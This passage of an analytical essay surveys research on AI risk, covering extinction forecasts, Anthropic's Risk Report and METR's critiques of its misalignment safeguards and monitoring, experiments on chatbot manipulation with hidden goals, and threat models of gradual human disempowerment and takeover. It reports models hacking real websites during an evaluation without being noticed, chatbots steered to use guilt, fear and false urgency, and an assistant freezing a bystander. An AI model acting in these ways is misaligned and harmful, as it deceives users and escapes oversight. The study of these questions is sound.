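Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by making people defend their estimates and rewarding accurate forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to exchange arguments for months. At the end, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts on AI and 0.38% among superforecasters. With today's population, that means about 240 million or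 30 million expected deaths. The debate did little to narrow the gap, so it doesn't seem to come from either side being unfamiliar with the other's arguments.

### Risk reports

AI companies also publish reports on the danger from their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July 2026, defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misalignment after safeguards. It divides misalignment into kinds, such as known faults and hidden faults that affect a model's behaviour in many situations. For each kind, it multiplies the probability that the fault exists by the expected harm if it does, and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

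This is expected loss with an extra factor for safeguards, but the report gives its ratings in words, which can't be multiplied. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists them. For known faults, the probability is high because Anthropic has already seen examples, while the expected harm and the unprevented fraction are both low. For hidden and widespread faults, the probability is "very low" and the unprevented fraction "somewhat low", with no rating for the harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, grants that the formula is true but calls it an accounting identity, which would be useful only if somebody could measure its terms.

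METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

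The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

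Outsiders can therefore partly examine a company's judgement of "low", but they cannot compare it numerically with another company's. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is true of the whole industry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

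### Three systems

Suppose three AI systems each serve two groups of 1,000 people, and every harm is equally bad for the person who suffers it.

| System | Harmed in group 1 | Harmed in group 2 | Expected number harmed | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | None |
| B | 2 | 12 | 14 | 1 percentage point |
| C | 1% chance of all 1,000 | 1% chance of all 1,000 | 20 | None |

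An auditor who looks only for disparities would approve A and C and reject B, which is expected to harm the fewest people. The developer of B could satisfy this auditor by harming ten more people in group 1, without helping anyone in group 2.

An analyst who looks only at expected loss would choose B, and would still choose it if all 14 victims belonged to group 2. Switching from A to B spares eight people in group 1 and harms two more in group 2. If group 2 is already worse off, those two have a reasonable complaint. The analyst could give losses in group 2 a weight of *w*, making the totals 10 + 10*w* for A and 2 + 12*w* for B. B still has the lower total unless a loss in group 2 counts at least four times as much as one in group 1.

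Neither the auditor nor the analyst can tell A from C. Weighting the groups doesn't help, because C's expected harm is also 10 in each group, which gives it the same weighted total as A. If A's victims are chosen at random, each person faces a 1% risk under either system.

Yet most people would care which system they got. A is certain to harm 20 people, but leaves 1,980 who can help them and demand changes. C has a 99% chance of harming nobody, but might harm everybody. If the harm is a refused overdraft, C may well be better, because probably nobody will suffer it. If the harm is death and the 2,000 people are a whole town, A seems much better, because the town survives. The curve of probability against consequence that Kaplan and Garrick recommended would distinguish the two systems. So would an expected utility calculation that treated the loss of everyone as more than 2,000 times as bad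 as the loss of one person.

### Checking the numbers

After a year of use, an auditor could check A and B against records of who was harmed, and test whether B's gap was due to chance. If the two groups faced the same risk, chance alone would divide 14 harms at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 only about 1.3% of the time. Such checks have limits, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. But ProPublica's critics could download its data, find a mistake and calculate how much it mattered.

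Records are much less useful for C. There is a 99% chance that they would show no harm, which would make C look the safest of the three. Even if the 1% risk recurred every year, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without incident. Reviewers of real systems face the same difficulty. In a March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That is some evidence against frequent major incidents, but a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year would have a 99.9% chance of causing none in five weeks.

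Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to record that one had come true. Researchers can still check whether forecasters are well calibrated on other questions, so that events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The record on AI is not reassuring. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

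*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Outcomes on questions like these can show who judged the pace of progress better, but not who is right about extinction, because someone could expect fast progress and still expect people to stay in control.

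Even a long record of good forecasts would not show whether the probability of AI extinction is 3% or 0.38%. If researchers could find 100 independent risks as likely as AI extinction, the chance that none of the disasters happened would be 68% if the true figure were 0.38%, and about 5% if it were 3%. Researchers have nowhere near that many cases to observe.

Researchers can still test parts of an estimate. Anthropic's low rating depends partly on the claim that its monitoring would catch a model doing something dangerous. Mowshowitz points out that in one of the company's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

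## Manipulation: is the harm in the method or in the result?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both count manipulation as a harm AI can do. In ethics research, a typical example is an app that plays on a lonely user's feelings to keep them talking. Safety researchers worry more about a campaign to change the minds of millions, run by a misaligned model or by a government using AI. The app seems objectionable because of how it treats the user, whatever happens next, while the campaign is frightening mainly because of what people might do once they are persuaded.

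### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

In the broadest sense, to persuade someone is to influence what they believe or do. Rational persuasion works through reasons that people can inspect and reject. Simon (2026) warns in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that rational persuasion is easily confused with manipulation. Coercion restricts a person's options by force or threats, as when a robber demands a wallet. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief.

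Manipulation is harder to define. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle imagines that Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Irving has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. He might charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, or put her in a mood that makes his option seem more appropriate than it is. Exaggerating is deceptive, but he could make her feel guilty without saying anything false.

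Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Such manipulation may cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to make up their own mind. Their definition fits an advertisement timed to reach a teenager who feels worthless. It fits guilt-tripping less well, since the person targeted may see exactly what the manipulator is doing. According to *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), one main account treats manipulation as trickery and the other as pressure short of coercion, and each covers only some of the clear cases.

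According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account of manipulation is a version of the trickery view. It holds that a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. For instance, Irving tries to make Tonya feel guilty when he knows she has nothing to feel guilty about. This account is hard to apply to a chatbot that has learned from user data that guilt keeps people talking, because the chatbot may have no view about when guilt is appropriate. Anyone who wants to call it manipulative must appeal to what its developers knew, or judge its behaviour by an outside standard.

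### Process harm and outcome harm

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) distinguish two ways manipulation can be harmful. Process harm lies in how a person is influenced, and outcome harm in what the person then believes, does or suffers. They hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it is an attempt to get around the person's ability to reason. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person.

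Method and result can come apart in either direction:

| | Good result for the user | Bad result for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reasons | A chatbot explains the evidence on smoking, and a smoker quits | A chatbot describes a fund fairly, and an investor buys it and loses money |
| Manipulation | A chatbot invents frightening figures, and a smoker quits | A chatbot invents a deadline and rushes an investor into a bad fund |

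Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026), *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts persuasion that uses facts to help people choose in their own interest with manipulation that tricks them into harmful choices. This contrast doesn't cover the investor who lost money after honest advice or the smoker who quit because of invented figures. The EU's AI Act also takes results into account, since it bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

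Process harm is probably not always a harm. Suppose a chatbot tries to make a user feel guilty for leaving, and the user laughs and closes the app. The user is no worse off, so on the counterfactual account there was no harm. The user also still made up their own mind, which a defender of process harm might say people have an interest in doing. The attempt looks more like a wrong than a harm. Even successful manipulation may not reduce autonomy as much as Susser and colleagues suppose. In a reply to their article, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that only empirical testing can show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

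### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They ran one experiment in each country on each of three subjects:

- In public policy, participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one.
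- In health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

Participants then learned more about the subject in one of three ways. Some turned over static cards that favoured one side. Others talked to the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. Under "non-explicit steering", its instructions included the goal and a ban on deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation. Under "explicit steering", they also required it to use specific manipulative cues.

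Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or donating, investing or spending part of their bonus. At the end, the researchers revealed that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

| What participants did | Static cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
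| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a group that shared their view of the policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested bonus money in their chosen strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up bonus money to try the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first three rows cover only people who initially opposed the side that the cards or model favoured. The model was most effective in finance, where it changed both people's beliefs and how they used real bonus money. It also raised petition signing from 34% to about 40%, but the differences in donations and supplement spending could be due to chance.

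The model did worst in health. Under non-explicit steering, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening the preferences of people who already favored the option it was promoting. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training made it cautious and dull on medical subjects, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive.

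Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the health and policy experiments, even though the experiments strengthened their beliefs less. A company that measured only beliefs, or tested only in Britain and America, would have missed this.

### More manipulative cues, but not more success

To measure process harm, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the policy conversations for eight cues:

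- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- attacks on an out-group
- doubt about the person's surroundings, such as the news media
- doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But the share of participants who changed sides, 49% and 46% respectively, did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

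Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These correlations don't establish causation, since a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The experiments also don't rule out that manipulation can work. In health, the share of participants who changed their preferred supplement rose from 41% to 55% with explicit steering, but the researchers did not count these cues there.

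These results suggest that manipulative methods don't reliably change minds, and that a company therefore can't count a model's manipulative cues before release and use the total to predict the damage. Training a model to stop using guilt would spare users some bad treatment, but might leave it just as able to talk them into a risky fund. A model that bullied people without success would pass a test that recorded only changed minds. If process and outcome are separate harms, a tester needs to measure both.

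Both measures are rough. The language model used to find cues was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. The count also leaves out the hidden goal, which was present in every conversation and would be central for Susser and colleagues. The outcome measure recorded changes of mind, whether or not they were bad for anyone. For some participants, the model recommended the safer fund, and following that advice may have been sensible.

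### AI against debaters and canvassers

The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders comes from Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

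In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion an average of 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The debaters moved it 8.3 points more, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Practising against the AI narrowed the gap without closing it. AI lost its advantage over the practised debaters only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. These limits cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

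In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence. This matters because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) asks whether AI's effects on attitudes correlate with its effects on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months. By then, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

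Hackenburg and colleagues measured results and did not set out to study manipulation. They told the AI to persuade by providing information, which is how rational persuasion works. But people can respond rationally only to claims they can assess, and few could check 37 claims in 15 minutes. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants' suspicions that the AI had lied were almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

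In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it, and allowed it to lie. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people it had argued into the theory found it more informative than did people it had argued out of it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote the theories. Lying to change people's beliefs is manipulation by Google DeepMind's definition, which treats deception as a special case. But the eight cues don't include plain false statements of fact, so a friendly and well-organised lie could go uncounted.

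### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most experiments ask people to sit through a conversation they might avoid in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

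Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert argument had a much smaller effect, even though its method was more objectionable. It comes closer to manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, although their definition also requires it to exploit some weakness.

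The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the topic, while everyone in the third group got a full conversation about it, so the comparison doesn't show that secrecy makes arguments weaker. An effect of 1 point may still matter. Among 10 million users it would mean 100,000 changed opinions, and someone concerned with process would add that the company had secretly tried to influence all 10 million. Still, the result fits the argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the outside world.

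### What happens when people are told

One way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to reveal the influence and see whether it still works. A good reason should still convince someone who knows the speaker wants to convince them, but a trick usually fails once its victim recognizes it.

Two experiments fit this pattern. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. Telling people beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by about 9 points. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives as they talked, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards its goal than those of people without the interface.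 This second test is imperfect because the interface also gave people reason to distrust the chatbot, so they may have dismissed some sound advice along with the tricks.

Some cases remain hard to classify. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists did not know this and followed the agent 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent. Its arguments were honest and neither option was clearly wrong, so it is hard to identify an outcome harm. But its preference was hidden and random, and most of the specialists would probably have wanted to know that.

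### A threshold for large-scale misuse

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google's critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory. It argues against very costly measures to protect such a model from theft, because it expects the harm to develop fairly slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

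This definition turns a concept about method into one mainly about results. It keeps the word "manipulative", but the rest concerns how far people's beliefs move and how much damage follows. A model that constantly tried to frighten users but never succeeded would fall below the threshold. So would one that cheated many people out of small sums, unless the total counted as severe. Google's lower tier, for less than severe harm, does not cover manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that minor harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, but the framework has no rule for deciding when it does.

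The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, which it defines as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm. That definition would cover a foreign intelligence service that used the model to spread panic, but not normally a company that designed its own chatbot to exploit customers. In April 2025, OpenAI instead removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks and left the problem to its other policies.

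### Dark patterns, companions and vulnerable users

Ethics research often starts with the company behind the product. *Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer article by Susser and colleagues, discusses advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers, software that nudges workers, and psychological profiling of voters. Related research covers dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Akbulut and colleagues cite DarkBench, a test for similar behaviour in chatbots, including flattery and tactics to keep users from leaving.

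Commercial influence can also be hidden inside useful advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search engine or a chatbot that could secretly promote sponsored titles. A reader might enjoy the sponsored book as much as any other and lose nothing by choosing it, but they could still reasonably object that they had asked for a recommendation and received an advertisement.

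The harm a companion chatbot does may depend on who the user is. Suppose a chatbot answers every goodbye by telling the user how lonely it will be. Most adults might lose a few minutes, while an isolated 14-year-old might stay up talking every night. The average effect could look harmless even if a few users were seriously affected, just as overall accuracy hid the errors on darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*. Google DeepMind's experiments can't settle how much the harm depends on the user, since Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship, romance, mental health and the targeting of vulnerable people to future research.

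### Where the two conceptions agree and where they part

Both sides would condemn a criminal who used AI to frighten thousands of pensioners into handing over their savings. The method exploits fear, the victims lose money, and their combined losses might be large enough to count as severe. Both would also condemn a government that used AI to deceive voters nationwide.

Ethics and safety researchers disagree more about manipulation that fails. An ethics researcher can object to a chatbot's attempt to exploit a grieving user even if the user ignores it. For someone who counts expected losses, a failed attempt matters only as evidence of what might happen next time. Still, if a model tried and failed to manipulate the engineers who oversee it, safety researchers would take that evidence as a serious warning.

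Honest persuasion with bad results is the opposite case. Suppose only one of two rival parties can afford AI canvassers. The AI openly represents that party, makes only accurate claims and wins over enough voters to decide the election. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could increase the influence of those who can pay for it, or of the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Someone who expects the winning party to govern badly can count the damage as part of an expected loss, but no voter has suffered process harm. Some voters might still resent the messages, since *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the US and the UK saw persuasive outreach as a threat to their freedom, but their resentment wouldn't make an honest argument manipulative. An ethics researcher who objects to the election would do better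 to call it a structural injustice, because the unfairness is that only one party could afford the canvassers.

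## Disempowerment: can one concept serve both sides?

People are disempowered when they lose the ability, individually or collectively, to judge, decide or shape events in line with their own values. The term appeals to both research communities. A safety researcher can apply it to a world where machines run everything and nobody can change course, and an ethics researcher to a tenant who has no say in an automated eviction. It might also cover supporters of the party that could not afford AI canvassers, even though nobody manipulated them.

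### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of control over AI in which no AI has to seek power and each one may do exactly what its owner asks. Most stories about losing control of AI instead involve a sudden takeover by a system with plans of its own.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures give people a good deal of what they want. People secure this partly deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people to run. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, institutions would need people less, and people would lose influence over them.

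In the economy, people can buy coffee because they earn wages, and they earn wages because employers need their work. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that workers have received around 60% of American GDP for over a century. A firm that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't, so a manager who would rather keep people may go out of business. As wages shrink, people do less of the spending, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which would speed up the change.

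A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages depends less on an educated and cooperative population. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil-rich states that can buy the loyalty of an elite and the army while giving less attention to everyone else. Automated police and armies would remove another check, since human soldiers can refuse an order.

In culture, ideas have so far needed human minds to spread, and a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write for one another could keep such a belief going. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's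 model.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can damage as well as correct one another. A healthy government might rein in an economy that has stopped serving people, but companies can also influence government, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape both law and public opinion. State support for everyone whom AI has put out of work would be a sensible remedy, but it could create a new weakness, because people who once had leverage over the government as taxpayers would depend on it for their income.

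The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but lose influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or other necessities. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe and think it could end in extinction.

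### Ownership and resistance

A common objection is that people without wages could live on shares, with AI advisers investing for them. On this view, as long as the advisers were loyal, these people would stay rich and could still tell the machines what to do. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on a state willing to enforce it. If their shares were stolen, people who lived entirely on dividends would have no wages to rebuild their savings.

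These replies make ownership look fragile, but they don't show that it would fail. They also leave open the possibility that the people who own most of the AI gain power over everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues mention this possibility but concentrate on power passing to AI systems themselves. Since most people own few shares, power concentrating among owners seems easier to foresee.

Another objection is that AI systems that really served their users would warn them about what was happening. But many systems will serve companies and ministries, and a warning doesn't help a manager whose competitors have already automated. So the disagreement is largely about whether people who see the danger could agree to slow down together.

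Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. Every feedback loop in their scenario makes matters worse, but disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide path to disempowerment less likely.

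Resistance seems likely, but the examples are less reassuring about whether it would succeed. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Later unions won more because employers still needed workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that leverage. They also warn that countries that keep people in charge may fall behind economically. Still, a gradual process gives people more time to react than a sudden takeover would, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely a reaction is to fail. They think that people can still intervene, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

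### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for loss of power in individual lives. It shares two authors with the earlier *Gradual Disempowerment*, and its other two are Anthropic researchers. The paper analyses 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

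Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not in itself count as disempowerment. A sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still act on their own values.

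Transcripts seldom reveal what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment:

- Reality distortion potential arises when the chatbot could give someone false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user hands over moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
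- Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over decisions or actions that express their values, such as what to write to someone they love.

They also recorded four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, for instance during a personal crisis. The rate of disempowerment potential generally rose with the severity of each factor.

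| What Sharma and colleagues measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
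| The same, in conversations about software | Below 1% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs was more common than severe potential to distort value judgements or actions, but all three appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076% rate for beliefs would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. In some of the cases behind the table, users sent messages that Claude had written for them, then came back to express regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The figures do not include people who regretted a message but never returned to say so.

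In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Conversations in which users had already acted against their values were rated well below average. A company that trained a model simply to please users might therefore encourage disempowerment. To test one such incentive, Sharma and colleagues took a model that scores answers during training and used it to select replies to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering ones. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies.

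The rate also rose among rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. But users choose whether to rate a conversation. If better models made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings even if nothing else had changed.

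The rates are rough estimates. Another Claude model rated the conversations on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe", and over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a person's. This test is lenient, because labelling every conversation "mild" would pass it in all but the severe cases. Disempowerment potential is also closer to a hazard than a harm. Sharma and colleagues say that a visit to the doctor has it too, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it.

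### When help for one person costs another

An assistant can serve its user well and still take control away from somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's AI that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, so that the rest of the team struggles to meet. The paper's simulation uses a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it, while an assistant moves boxes to help the user.

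Yang and colleagues measure how much control the bystander has by its empowerment, *E*:

*E* = *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the bystander's next three actions, *S* is the state of the grid afterwards, and *I* is their mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about the result from knowing the actions. In a simpler case with only one action, if the bystander is equally likely to choose any of four moves and each leads to a different square, *E* is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If boxes block all four moves, the bystander stays put whichever it chooses, and *E* is 0. Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over a run is lower than it would be with an assistant that moved at random.

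Some assistants were trained to increase the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
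| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more damage, but their objective mattered a great deal once they could freeze the bystander for three turns. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment already models the bystander as moving at random, so it has less to gain from freezing it.

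In a further test, the researchers trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the usual assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned less reward, and the mathematics does not determine how much weight each of them should get.

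Using a random assistant as the baseline affects what counts as disempowerment. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the trained assistant leaves it there. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by luck, so failing to help counts as a loss under this measure, much as Batman's decision to keep the golf clubs does under the counterfactual account. The measure also doesn't include what people care about. A prisoner who moved to a larger cell would probably score higher, even if all they wanted was to go home.

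### Present harms as a path to catastrophe

Other researchers connect the two communities' concerns by cause and effect. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. For example, fake videos and mass surveillance might destroy trust in government while automation destabilises the economy. A cyberattack that a healthier society would have survived could then cause the collapse.

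Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario requires an eventual collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, might happen while the economy keeps growing and without any visible breakdown.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already argued that AI does not need human-level intelligence to contribute to extinction. They use the term "existential risk factor" for something that is not itself a catastrophe but makes one more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

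They trace several such paths from AI that existed or was close to deployment in 2022. Recommendation algorithms that spread false claims about vaccines could weaken the response to a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19. Competition between states over AI could raise the risk of nuclear war and draw money and attention away from other dangers. Surveillance could help a repressive government make itself permanent, which would count as an existential catastrophe under their definition, even if nobody died.

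Even a weak link of this kind could matter a great deal, because a slight rise in the chance of extinction greatly increases the expected loss. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show only that such links are plausible, and do not estimate how strong they are. Some effects of AI could also lower the risk, since it might help to detect a pandemic early.

Many ethics researchers would welcome the extra reason to act on present harms, but might still object to making it the main reason. The woman whose loan application the bank rejected has a complaint whether or not her case makes collapse more likely. If harms mattered only as risk factors, a stereotype that didn't weaken any institution wouldn't matter.

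### Domination

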